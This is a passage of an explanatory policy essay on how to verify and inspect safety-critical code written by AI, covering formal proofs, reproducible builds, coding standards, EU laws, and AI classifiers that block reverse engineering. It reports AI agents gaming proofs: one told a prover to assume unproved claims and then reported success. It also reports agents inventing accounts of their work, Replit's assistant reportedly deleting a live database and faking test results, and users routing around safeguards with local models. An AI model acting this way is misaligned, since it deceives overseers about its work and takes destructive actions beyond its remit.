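Verifying software is expensive, though perhaps no more so than other ways of making it very reliable. An undated document from Trustworthy Systems puts the cost of verified software at $200 to $400 per line. The group compares seL4 with conventional high-level security certification, which costs about $1,000 per line by an industry rule of thumb. These figures come from people with an interest in verification, and neither appears to be recent.

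Size is a bigger problem. Heiser says the effort of a proof grows with the square of the specification's length. At the original pace, a proof for a specification ten times as long as seL4's would take about 1,100 person-years. Dividing the program into ten independent parts could reduce that to 110, but real programs can rarely be divided that way.

Even so, Heiser reports that seL4 runs in national security systems and in electric cars that NIO has sold since 2024. But it is hard to use because it lacks basic services such as a file system, which developers have to add.

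### Attacking a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether verified software could protect a system much larger than a kernel. The main test vehicle in its HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) programme was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself.

In 2013, professional hackers working for DARPA broke into the original version. They could have crashed it or flown it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers. Engineers then split the software into compartments running on seL4, which let the compartments communicate only through approved channels.

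DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the hackers had six weeks to break into the new version and failed. DARPA then gave them access to the compartment that ran the camera, and they could not break out of it. In February 2017 the team repeated the attack during a flight with people on board, using rogue camera software and an infected USB stick. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

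Much of the helicopter's software had no proof. DARPA writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's compartment, but seL4's developers are more careful and say their tools did not yet prove the security of the whole system. Six weeks of failed attacks are good evidence but not a proof. The work was also costly. One project within the programme had a budget of $18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*.

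The experiment suggests a practical way to use code that nobody can read. An owner can isolate the code so that it cannot do much harm, and then needs a proof only that the isolation holds. This would work for a camera or an entertainment system, but it would not have helped with the Polish trains, because the software that controls a train's power must be able to cut it.

### Proofs written by AI

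People wrote most of seL4's proof by hand. AI can now do much of this work, and researchers have begun to measure how much.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked them to write both the program and its proof. Most tasks involved a single function. Two of the three languages used, Dafny and Verus (which is for Rust programs), leave much of the proof to automatic solvers. The third, Lean, usually needs a more explicit argument.

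| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The last column is more useful to an owner than SRE-Bench's best-of-four scores, because here the owner can run all nine models and use the proof checker to identify a correct program.

Those models are now more than a year old. Vero, from August 2026, is a harder test in which agents write programs with several connected modules and prove them correct in Lean. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, finished 27 of the 43 programs within 90 minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight. Ten programs were beyond every agent, even when the agents were given the code and only had to write the proofs.

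GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but a program may violate the ones left unproved, and one gap is enough for a backdoor. The programs were also small. GPT-5.5 typically wrote about 65 lines of code and more than 1,000 lines of proof. Newer models such as Astra would probably do better, but the programs in Vero are still far smaller than a signalling system.

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 prove all 4,257 lemmas (smaller theorems that support larger ones) in the core of Iris, a framework for verifying programs that do several things at once. One such proof can take an expert days. The model worked without expert help and also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries.

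However, people had already worked out which lemmas Iris needed, and Vero's agents struggled most with finding these intermediate steps. Iris and its human-written proofs are also public, so Opus 4.7 may have seen many of them in training. The result shows that AI can do a large amount of expert proof work, but it is weaker evidence that AI can plan the proof of a large new program.

Both projects also needed more than a simple checker. Kan and colleagues automatically rejected attempts that left steps unproved, assumed the conclusion or dropped the theorem they were meant to prove. Vero's grader rejected some of GPT-5.5's work as cheating, and these rejections accounted for 14% of the specifications the model failed to complete. An owner must therefore confirm that the AI proved the right theorem from acceptable assumptions, which is not automatic but takes far less work than reading the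 program.

Requiring a proof may also make code simpler. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. The simpler programs were less efficient, but that would often be a good trade-off for safety-critical software.

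### What the specification leaves out

Like the bank's flawed function, programs in real benchmarks can pass their proofs and still be wrong. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. The proofs for these were valid but did not establish what the researchers had intended.

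As a partial remedy, Vero lets an agent submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet or contradicts another. These proofs caught several errors that human reviewers had missed, but they cannot show that a specification is complete. Heiser says no method can, because what people expect of a program is informal.

This matters especially for backdoors. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The XZ Utils backdoor would have violated that requirement, so a proof covering the whole login process would have failed.

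But nobody would naturally have written that requirement for a compression program. The obvious specification is that unpacking a compressed file gives back the original, and a program with a backdoor could meet it. A proof about SSH could also have failed to rule out the backdoor if it relied on the assumption that the other code loaded with SSH was harmless. Although the requirement is easy to state, proving it means covering everything that can affect a login.

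A good answer to this problem is to specify all of a program's permitted behaviour instead of a few desirable properties. The seL4 proof does this for the kernel's C code. Every behaviour of that code has to appear in the specification, so a hidden function would have to appear there too.

The same approach could have helped the Polish rail operator. A specification might require that a train has power whenever the driver asks for it and none of ten listed faults is present. Software that also cut the power at a competitor's workshop could not meet this requirement, so no valid proof would exist. Whoever wrote the specification would not have to anticipate a shutdown based on GPS coordinates.

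The owner or a regulator would have to write or at least approve the list of faults, because a manufacturer could add an unjustified condition to it. Such a condition is much easier to find in a list than in a binary. For a complicated system, though, a complete specification may be so long that it is also hard to read. If an AI wrote it, the owner would again have to review AI-written text that few people have time to check.

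### Timing, hardware and surroundings

Even with a perfect specification, a proof covers only what it models. According to *What the Proofs Assume*, seL4's developers assume that about 340 lines of low-level ARM code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct. They also assume that the hardware works as described and that devices that can write directly to memory do not misbehave. A hardware trojan could break either of the last two assumptions.

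The seL4 proof of confidentiality also does not cover timing leaks, in which a program reveals a secret through how long it takes to respond. In June 2026, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) still discussed obstacles to proving that a protection against these leaks works. The proofs apply only when the kernel uses a single processor core, although most modern processors have several.

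seL4's developers reply that these are not weaknesses of proof in particular. Unverified software depends on the same hardware, usually without anyone listing the assumptions. A short list tells reviewers where to look, and checking 1,540 lines of unverified code is far more manageable than checking the whole kernel. This is a convincing reply for a kernel. It also means that an auditor should read the list of assumptions as carefully as the specification.

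The reply is weaker when a specification concerns the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine DNA-synthesis machines that will not run without a proof of safety. Such a proof would need a reliable model of what any given piece of DNA could do to people, which biologists do not have. Engineers do have good models of a train's brakes and can test them on real track. Proof is therefore most useful where people understand a system's physical environment well, as they do for many traditional safety-critical systems.

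### Does the binary match the source?

Reading source code can never fully rule out a backdoor in the binary. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in a 1984 lecture.

Developers usually compile a new version of a compiler with an older one. Thompson pointed out that a tampered compiler could add a backdoor to another program and pass the tampering on to later versions of itself. The source code of both programs could then be clean, so reading it would not reveal the problem.

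David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler from an unrelated source:

1. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler.
2. The auditor uses the result to compile the same source again.
3. The auditor compares this final binary with the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source.

The two final binaries should be identical, even though different compilers started the process. If they are, the suspect compiler matches its source, unless the second compiler contains the same tampering. The source could still contain an ordinary backdoor, so someone has to read it.

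Another option is to prove that a binary matches its source. For some processors, automatic tools have proved this for seL4, so its users do not have to trust the compiler. In principle, a proof about a binary could also cover a program that an AI wrote directly in machine code, without any source.

For most software, the practical option is a reproducible build. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) gives the project's definition, which is that anyone with the same source, build instructions and build environment can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. Many builds fail this test for mundane reasons, such as recording the date or a folder name in the binary. Once developers remove these differences, any that remain deserve investigation.

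In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced in May that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, would block new packages from its next release if independent machines could not reproduce them. The same applies to existing packages that stop being reproducible. By then, 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in that release were reproducible. Gevers confirmed in a follow-up message that the rule has exceptions, and Debian (2026) lists one for a version of the package bpftune.

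The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that promotes the practice, cites a study that found a reproducibility rate of up to 93% for the Nix package collection in 2024. IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps, had reached two-thirds. The report also describes a tool that lets a Debian system refuse any package that independent rebuilders have not confirmed.

Independent rebuilds make it much harder to slip something into a binary unnoticed, because an attacker would have to compromise several builders in the same way. But if every builder uses the same tampered compiler, they will all produce the same bad binary, so Wheeler's test is still useful.

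Reproducible builds can also start from the wrong source. Rebuilding XZ Utils from its release packages would probably have reproduced the backdoor, whereas a build from the public repository would have differed.

A manufacturer can use reproducible builds without publishing its code. An independent laboratory could receive the source in confidence, rebuild the binary and publish its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the binary does. A rail operator could compare this with the fingerprint of the software in its trains. A match would show that the software was built from the source the laboratory received, but the laboratory would still have to read that source or check a proof about it to establish how the software behaves.

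## Which rules already require code to be readable or open to inspection?

A laboratory can rebuild a binary only if the manufacturer provides the source, and few manufacturers do so unless required. Some existing rules require code to be readable. Others require developers to show what each part of a program is for, or let an authority demand the source. If none of these rules covers a product, its owner has to rely on reverse engineering, if the law and the owner's tools allow it.

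### Browser extensions

Browser extensions are small programs that add features to a web browser, often with access to everything on the pages a user visits. On 1 October 2018 Google announced that its Chrome Web Store would "no longer allow extensions with obfuscated code". The rule, published in the Chromium Blog post *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by default* (2018), also covered code that an extension fetches from the web. Developers of existing extensions had 90 days to comply.

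Google's main reason was that obfuscation made its reviews much harder. It also argued that honest developers would lose little. Extension code runs on the user's machine, so obfuscation cannot stop a determined reader, and it makes programs slower and larger.

According to Google, over 70% of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions it blocked contained obfuscated code. That figure predates the ban, so it can't show whether the ban worked. It is also hard to interpret because Google did not give the share of honest extensions that were obfuscated. Suppose 20 of 1,000 extensions were malicious, and that 70% of those and 10% of the honest ones were obfuscated. The store would then have 14 obfuscated malicious extensions and 98 obfuscated honest ones. Obfuscation would be a useful warning sign, but seven out of eight obfuscated extensions would be honest.

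In the years after the ban, extensions containing malware stayed in the Chrome Web Store for an average of 380 days, according to Hsu, Tran and Fass in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (2024). Nobody has published a comparable figure from before 2018, so the ban may still have helped.

Google still allows minification, which shrinks a program by removing spaces and comments and shortening names. A reviewer can easily restore the layout, but not the names or comments. Mozilla's ban on obfuscated code in Firefox add-ons took effect on 10 June 2019, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla is gearing up to tackle shady add-ons on Firefox* (2019). Its current rules deal with minification better than Google's because they also cover code that is hard to read for innocent reasons.

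Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* state that code "must be provided in a way that is reviewable". A developer who submits minified or machine-generated code must also supply the original source and instructions for reproducing the build. Mozilla uses this source only for review and does not redistribute it. Reviewers can ask a developer to restructure unreviewable code, and Mozilla can reject or block an extension if its developer does not supply the source.

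The power to demand restructuring matters most for AI-written code, which can be confusing even though nobody obfuscated it.

### Voting machines

Many states require voting machines to meet the US Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG), which are voluntary at the federal level. The 2005 version sets detailed limits on code style. For example, no more than half of a program's modules should exceed 60 lines, and none should exceed 240. These limits do not apply to code from commercial code generators. The exemption predates language models, but extending it to them would create a large loophole.

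Version 2.0 of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG), which the Election Assistance Commission adopted in 2021, states the aim more generally: "Voting system logic is clear, meaningful, and well-structured." *Integrating VVSG2.0 Protocols* (2026), from the voting machine maker Hart InterCivic, explains that all new applications for certification must now use version 2.0. Machines certified under the 2005 version can receive only the updates needed to keep them in service, so code written to the old rules will stay in use for years.

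A 2007 draft would have banned any function that the machine's required features did not justify. This is close to a direct ban on backdoors, but a reviewer would still have to find the unjustified function.

The voting rules also provide some of the best evidence that an official review can miss a lot. In 2007 California asked independent teams to examine machines from three manufacturers, all of which had already passed federal certification. Given the source code and several weeks, the teams found serious vulnerabilities in every system. The earlier laboratories had read code too, but largely to check it against the standards, whereas California's teams were trying to break in. (The federal standards of the time also exempted unmodified commercial software, such as operating systems, from code examination.)

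In addition to readable code, Version 2.0 requires "software independence", meaning that an undetected fault in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the election result. In practice, this usually means paper ballots that officials can count by hand. Few other safety-critical systems have an equally good check. Flight software, for example, does not produce a result that people can recount by hand.

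### Tracing every line to a reason

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in 2011, and American and European regulators accept it as a way to show that software is safe. It assigns software a level from A to E according to how bad a failure would be. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives; level D has 26, and level E has none.

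At levels A to C, developers write requirements for the whole program, break them down into detailed ones, and trace each detailed requirement to the code that implements it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, which should reveal any code without one. Reviewers check that the code follows the requirements and the project's coding standard. At level A, someone other than the author must do much of this checking, and developers must also account for anything the compiler adds that they cannot trace to the source. Level D does not require a review of the source.

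Tests give a second chance to find unexplained code. Suppose an aircraft's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, should deploy if the wheels are on the ground and either pilot pulls a lever. That makes three conditions with eight possible combinations. Level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and four are enough:

| Wheels on ground | First pilot's lever | Second pilot's lever | Reversers deploy |
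|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pulled | – | Yes |
| Yes | – | Pulled | Yes |
| Yes | – | – | No |
| No | Pulled | – | No |

Suppose someone has added a fourth condition that blocks the reversers after a certain date. The tests come from the requirements, which do not mention a date, so no test would make that condition take effect. The coverage report would show that the condition never changed the outcome, and the developers would have to explain or remove it.

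This could expose a crude hidden function even if every reviewer had overlooked it. However, the manufacturer produces most of the records, and the regulator examines only a sample. The standard is designed to catch honest mistakes, not deliberate deception by a company. AI adds a difficulty because a model can write the code, the requirements and the tests. If it derives the requirements from finished code, all three will match, even if the code contains a function nobody asked for. An owner should therefore insist that someone else write or approve the requirements before the code is written.

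Requirements can also be wrong even when code is carefully traced to them. The flight-control function behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, largely did what its requirements specified, but those requirements allowed one faulty sensor to make it push the nose down repeatedly.

### Rules about the code's structure

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, addresses legibility more directly. Its software part lists "readability and comprehensibility" among the properties source code should have, along with simplicity and suitability for modification. To achieve them, it recommends low complexity, no hidden flow of data or control, and no recursion (functions that call themselves). The strength of each recommendation depends on how dangerous a failure would be. A company can use other methods if it explains why they are adequate.

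MISRA C, first published for the car industry in 1998, restricts the programming language C to a safer and more predictable subset. For instance, it bans code that can never run. Developers must follow its mandatory rules, but they can depart from a "required" rule if they document the reason, and they have more freedom with advisory rules. Automatic tools can check many of the rules, so checking a large amount of AI-written code against them would take little work.

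The ten rules usually attributed to NASA come from Gerard Holzmann, a computer scientist at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who published them in *The Power of Ten* (2006). They include:

- simple control flow, without recursion;
- a fixed upper limit on every loop;
- functions short enough to print on one sheet of paper, or about 60 lines;
- at least two automatic checks for impossible conditions in an average function;
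- no warnings from the compiler or from code-checking tools.

If a tool gives a false warning because it cannot analyze the code correctly, Holzmann wants the programmer to rewrite the code. This makes the programmer responsible for clarity, which is especially reasonable when the programmer is an AI that can rewrite a function in seconds.

NASA's software requirements also limit the complexity of safety-critical components to 15, counted as the number of independent paths through a function, unless someone reviews and approves an exception. Such a limit would affect AI agents, which wrote many overly complex functions in the SlopCodeBench experiments.

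The evidence that structural rules prevent faults is thin. In *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008), Boogerd and Moonen compared violations of MISRA C with known faults in an industrial project. Violations of only a minority of the rules predicted faulty lines better than chance. They also warned that changing working code to satisfy a rule can introduce new faults. Their study covered accidental faults in one project, so it does not show how much the rules help a reviewer looking for a backdoor.

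These standards apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Under DO-178C, a developer can skip a check only by showing that the tool replacing it is reliable enough. That would be very hard to show for a language model, because its answers vary, so AI-written code has to pass all the usual checks.

Regulators have concentrated on AI that is part of a product. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI in medical devices, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's proposal of November 2025 covers machine learning in aviation. Neither sets a legibility standard for ordinary code that an AI wrote, and the Pentagon's rules on AI coding don't set one either.

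### When European authorities can ask for the source

Three EU laws give authorities access to information about a product's software. All three require a reasoned request, and none gives the product's owner the same right.

| Law | What authorities can obtain | When | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | "Source code or programming logic" in the technical file | If they need it to check the safety requirements | 20 January 2027 |
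| AI Act | Source code of a high-risk AI system | If they need it and other checks are "exhausted or proved insufficient" | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Data and internal documents on design, development and vulnerability handling | If they need them to check the cybersecurity requirements | 11 December 2027 |

The Machinery Regulation is the most useful of these for conventional control software. Manufacturers must keep the technical file for at least ten years, so an authority can ask for the code long after the sale. Machines must also log each version of their safety software that is installed, which would help in a dispute about tampering. But the regulation does not cover trains, so it would not have helped in the Newag case.

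The AI Act lets an authority inspect source code only as a last resort, after it has tried testing the system and reading its documentation. Even then, the source code may reveal little without the model's weights. The act also lets the independent bodies that assess some systems examine a trained model, including its parameters, but only after other methods have failed. The act covers AI systems, so ordinary braking software does not fall under it just because an AI wrote the code.

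The later dates come from an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The December 2027 date applies to uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and the August 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Until those dates, the right to see source code has little practical value, since its purpose is to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply.

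The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on access does not mention source code. The Act requires manufacturers to list their products' software components, but the list only has to cover the top level. It could therefore omit a component such as XZ Utils, which reached SSH through other software.

None of the three laws requires source code to be readable. A manufacturer could hand over AI-written code that the authority's experts cannot follow and still comply fully. The laws are also too new to know whether they will help authorities find hidden functions.

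### What owners may do themselves

An owner who cannot get a program's source code may want to decompile the binary. The EU's 2009 Software Directive lets lawful users observe and test a program while running it, but they may decompile it without permission only if this is "indispensable" for making another program work with it. They may decompile only the necessary parts, and a contract cannot take this right away.

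The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Top System* (2021), a dispute between a software company and the Belgian state, that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, even if that means disabling a function. A contract can set conditions on such corrections but cannot prohibit them altogether.

An owner whose train will not start could rely on that judgment, although the manufacturer might reply that a deliberate lock is not an error. Neither exception clearly covers an owner whose system works normally and who only wants to check it for backdoors. An owner should therefore make sure the purchase contract includes the right to decompile the software for security inspection, or to hire someone else to do it.

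American law is more favourable to inspection in some ways. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a federal appeals court held that disassembling a program can be fair use if there is a legitimate reason to do it and no other way to reach the program's unprotected ideas. But the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 separately bans breaking the digital locks that control access to a program. One exception covers security testing authorised by the computer's owner or operator. The Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions every three years, and renewed one for good-faith security research in October 2024.

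These temporary exemptions do not permit anyone to distribute tools for breaking the locks, so each researcher may have to build their own. American courts have also enforced contracts that prohibit reverse engineering, so an owner who signed one may be less free to inspect a program than a European who has the same program.

Regulators have sometimes opposed letting owners inspect code. In July 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency opposed a copyright exemption for car software because it feared that people would tamper with emission controls. Two months later it accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised official tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers had found the first evidence by measuring exhaust on the road, without reading any code.

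### When the AI declines to read a binary

Even an owner with a clear legal right to reverse engineer a device may find that the best AI models will not do it. In autumn 2026, people began using a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They replaced the software on smart televisions and revived devices that manufacturers had abandoned. By early November, many were being blocked. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, describes users whose requests Claude refused and others whose accounts OpenAI had restricted, including a developer banned for "cyber abuse" after working on Samsung televisions.

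Neither company has formally banned reverse engineering, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* ("Coding agents put the brakes on reverse engineering"). The interruptions come from classifiers, separate programs that check requests for signs of dangerous hacking. Anthropic sends flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which then handles the rest of the session. Classifiers cannot determine from a request who owns the device, and one user reported a false alarm while analysing a network driver for their own 3D printer.

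The companies' main reason is that the same skill helps attackers. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June, it warned that the model's hacking abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they sometimes catch harmless requests, but says they trigger in less than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, most of whom never open a binary, so the rate is probably far higher for those who do.

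OpenAI gives a similar reason. It rates its GPT-6 Cyber model "Critical" for cybersecurity risk. In *Cybersecurity checks*, it warns that the monitoring may flag legitimate research while the company is calibrating it. If a customer has not given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access. OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni called the Codex blocks "mostly accidental" and said the company was fixing them.

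Koebler sees big AI companies protecting other big companies from their customers, and one restriction fits that description. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reported on 2 November that an Anthropic employee had confirmed the company told Claude Code not to recreate other people's games, because doing so infringes intellectual property. But security is a more convincing explanation for the restrictions on binary analysis, since both companies make exceptions for people whose identity and purpose they have checked.

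The safeguards still restrict owners most when they lack the source code. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "binary-based vulnerability scanning" among the requests that can trigger a switch, whereas scanning source code remains allowed. The switch probably reduces ability a lot, since even Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, did far worse on SRE-Bench than Opus 5.5, though under stricter test conditions.

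Verified access is the obvious remedy. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and the lowest covers malware analysis and checking for vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply for it with a government-issued ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The higher tiers, for offensive testing, are open only to organisations. Approved users may still encounter some blocks, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its discretion.

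Approval normally covers only work on the applicant's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm needs separate permission to work for customers. A group like Dragon Sector, which examined trains for a workshop working for the operator, would therefore need more than ordinary verified access. An owner who expects to need outside help should arrange the extra permission before anything breaks down.

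Some users are moving to open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers without a provider's classifiers. Cornelißen mentions GLM as one choice, but GLM-5.2 did very poorly on SRE-Bench. Running a model locally also gives users no new legal right to decompile a program.

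## Should safety-critical AI-written code have to be legible?

Safety-critical AI-written code probably should have to be legible, at least in the parts whose failure could hurt someone. A legibility requirement should test whether outside reviewers understand the code, rather than whether it follows a style guide. It could still let a company obfuscate the copy it ships.

Some engineers would accept any code, readable or not, that comes with a proof or passes enough tests, and some developers already leave the reading to AI. Others care mainly that a readable copy exists and that owners and regulators can get it.

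### Source that people can read

Many open-source projects require a person to understand AI-written code before submitting it. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that 88 of 118 AI policies require human oversight. Contributors to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, "must read, review, and understand all AI-assisted output". Maintainers of these projects want someone who can explain the code and take responsibility for it.

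The person who could explain the code is often missing. In a survey of reviewers, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that 70.9% would ask for clarification of complicated logic in human-written code, but only 50.0% would for AI-written code. Whoever prompted the AI may not know the answer. Some reviewers said they would reject the change until a person explained it.

A serious objection is that readable code can still mislead. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* points out that AI-written code looks plausible even when it is wrong, and that people tend to trust automated systems too much. Sensible names and a tidy layout could make a reviewer less likely to suspect a fault.

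This is a good reason to use other checks alongside reading, but not to accept code that nobody can read. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the students accepted more of a model's incorrect programs when training had made its code harder to follow.

Another objection is that there is too much code to review closely. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) argues that reviewing everything at the usual speed would use up all the time that AI saves, while reviewing nothing would leave regulated companies without evidence of oversight. It recommends closer oversight where the stakes are higher. One developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) would accept systems that engineers can diagnose and reconstruct on demand, using logs and diagrams. That seems reasonable for a scheduling page, but engineers may not be asked to diagnose a braking system until after someone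 has been hurt.

Legibility may also reduce performance, as it did in the prover-verifier experiments. Most control software can probably run a little slower without causing problems. If a function has to be very fast, its maker can write a simple, readable version and prove that the fast version does the same thing.

### Proof instead of reading

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Programmers could then ignore the code altogether. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty would move to writing the specification, but says this is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

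*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by a developer of the proof language Lean, adds the condition that the proof checker should be small enough for people to audit completely and should not come from the company that sells the AI.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one researcher directed AI agents for five weeks to produce an application, a verified compiler and a processor design that was sent for manufacture. No person reviewed any of the proofs.

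A more radical version relies on tests without proofs. One rule at the security company StrongDM is "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that this upends how we assign responsibility for software, and that regulators are not prepared for it.

Tests alone are not enough to verify safety-critical code. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, says that only the simplest software systems can be tested comprehensively with current methods. Even a programmer who rarely reviews the AI-written code in one security-critical project warns in *Software 2.0* that most projects lack the properties that make so little review possible.

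Proofs are much stronger, but the specification may be incomplete. The Lean essay describes how Claude converted the compression program zlib to Lean and proved that unpacking a compressed file always returns the original, for files under a gigabyte. A version with a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils could still meet that specification.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software, about 78,000 lines long, nearly all of it written by AI agents. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 separate claims about the software, but for most of the programs these claims covered only crashes and similar errors, not whether the program did what it was meant to do.

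In one program, an agent swapped two values in the formula for an encryption key. All the proofs passed because nobody had specified the order of the values. The connection to OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, seemed to work, but the first encrypted message failed. The faulty line was no harder to read than a correct one, so a human reader could easily have missed the mistake too, and would have noticed it only by comparing the line with the published standard.

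Philipp's answer is to combine proofs with standard test cases, trials against independently written programs, and human review of the specification. This is convincing, and it now takes much less work than it did. One encryption program took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks of work by a junior developer on a similar one, though Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative.

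But Philipp also found that somebody still has to look at the code. When an agent could not prove some claims, it told the prover to assume they were true and reported success. A human reviewer caught this. After a new rule banned such assumptions, the agent began excluding parts of the code from proof. An automatic ban on exclusions would not work, because some are legitimate. Proof therefore reduces how much people must read, but they still have to understand what it leaves out.

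### Leaving the reading to AI

If AI can read code faster and more cheaply than people can, perhaps code only needs to be legible to AI. Some developers already work this way. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for code that a team accepts before anyone can explain it. When such code fails, one developer said, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it".

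*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare business that used AI agents to write its software. The person in charge had no formal training in software engineering and could not realistically review the code. Separate agents reviewed each change without seeing the conversation that had produced it. The person in charge tried the result in a test system and decided whether to release it.

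The agents and automatic checks sometimes gave false reassurance. Several monitors confirmed steps in the backup process without establishing that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report left out checks that had produced no result. If only 60 of 100 checks had run and 57 had passed, such a report would show a 95% pass rate, although 43 checks had failed or never run. In the worst incident, a monitor mistook a long task for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the business.

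The reviewing agents also used the same family of models as the agents that wrote the code, so they may have had the same blind spots. Quarkslab's tests showed that an agent may invent an account of work it never did. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) recounts a more damaging case, in which Replit's AI coding assistant reportedly deleted a company's live database and generated false test results.

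The best reply is to calibrate an AI reviewer like an instrument. The operator in the healthcare case recreated known faults to see whether the checks would catch them. A company can test its AI reviewers the same way, use models from several developers, and count every missing result as a failure. It can also prevent reviewers from changing anything on their own.

These precautions are sensible and make AI review a valuable addition to code that people can read, but not a good substitute for it. Models from different developers learn from much of the same data, and *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents can struggle to understand code. If two AI reviewers disagree about a fault, or both approve a device that then injures someone, a person has to be able to find out which claims are true.

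### A readable copy in safe hands

A maker can give reviewers readable source and still ship a version that is harder to read. Mozilla's rules for browser add-ons already allow this, and so does the Pentagon's usual procedure for weapons.

In 2010 the FDA offered a voluntary arrangement of this kind, in which its experts would analyse the code of infusion pumps before formal review, according to its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*. In August 2026 it asked for views on a similar idea for AI models. Developers could give the FDA confidential information about a large model, and the agency would refer to it when assessing devices that use the model (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). That proposal does not cover ordinary code written by AI, but the same kind of confidential file could hold source code.

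Source escrow could extend this access to owners. A workable policy would have to settle at least these points:

- The maker deposits the source, build instructions and specification for every version it ships, not just the first.
- The escrow holder rebuilds each version and confirms that it matches the shipped binary, including any obfuscation.
- Independent reviewers inspect the source before the product goes into service.
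- The owner can have the source examined after an unexplained failure, or take over maintenance if the maker closes or ends support.

Without the second point, the holder may discover during an emergency that the deposit is incomplete or out of date.

The obvious objection to escrow is that an organisation holding the source code for thousands of medical devices, trains and power stations would attract spies, criminals and competitors. One successful break-in could expose all of it, whereas today an attacker would have to break into each company separately.

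Several holders could share the work, keep the deposits offline, and require two people to open one. Inspectors could read the code on the holder's premises without taking a copy. Makers should keep passwords and encryption keys out of the source, so that a leak would not by itself let anyone into a device.

AI has also weakened the case for secrecy. Attackers can already buy many devices and extract the binaries, and Astra read SRE-Bench's protected binaries almost as well as the unprotected ones. Leaked source code would therefore help a capable attacker less than it used to. It would still reveal names, comments and design notes missing from the binary, so makers have a legitimate interest in tight security. For some weapons, even a well-guarded extra copy of the source may be too risky. For a civilian product that can injure people, the benefit of inspection seems clearly greater than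 the risk of a leak.

However, access does not make code legible. A maker could deposit a million lines of confusing AI-written code and still satisfy every point in the list, so the policy also needs a standard for legibility.

### How to measure legibility

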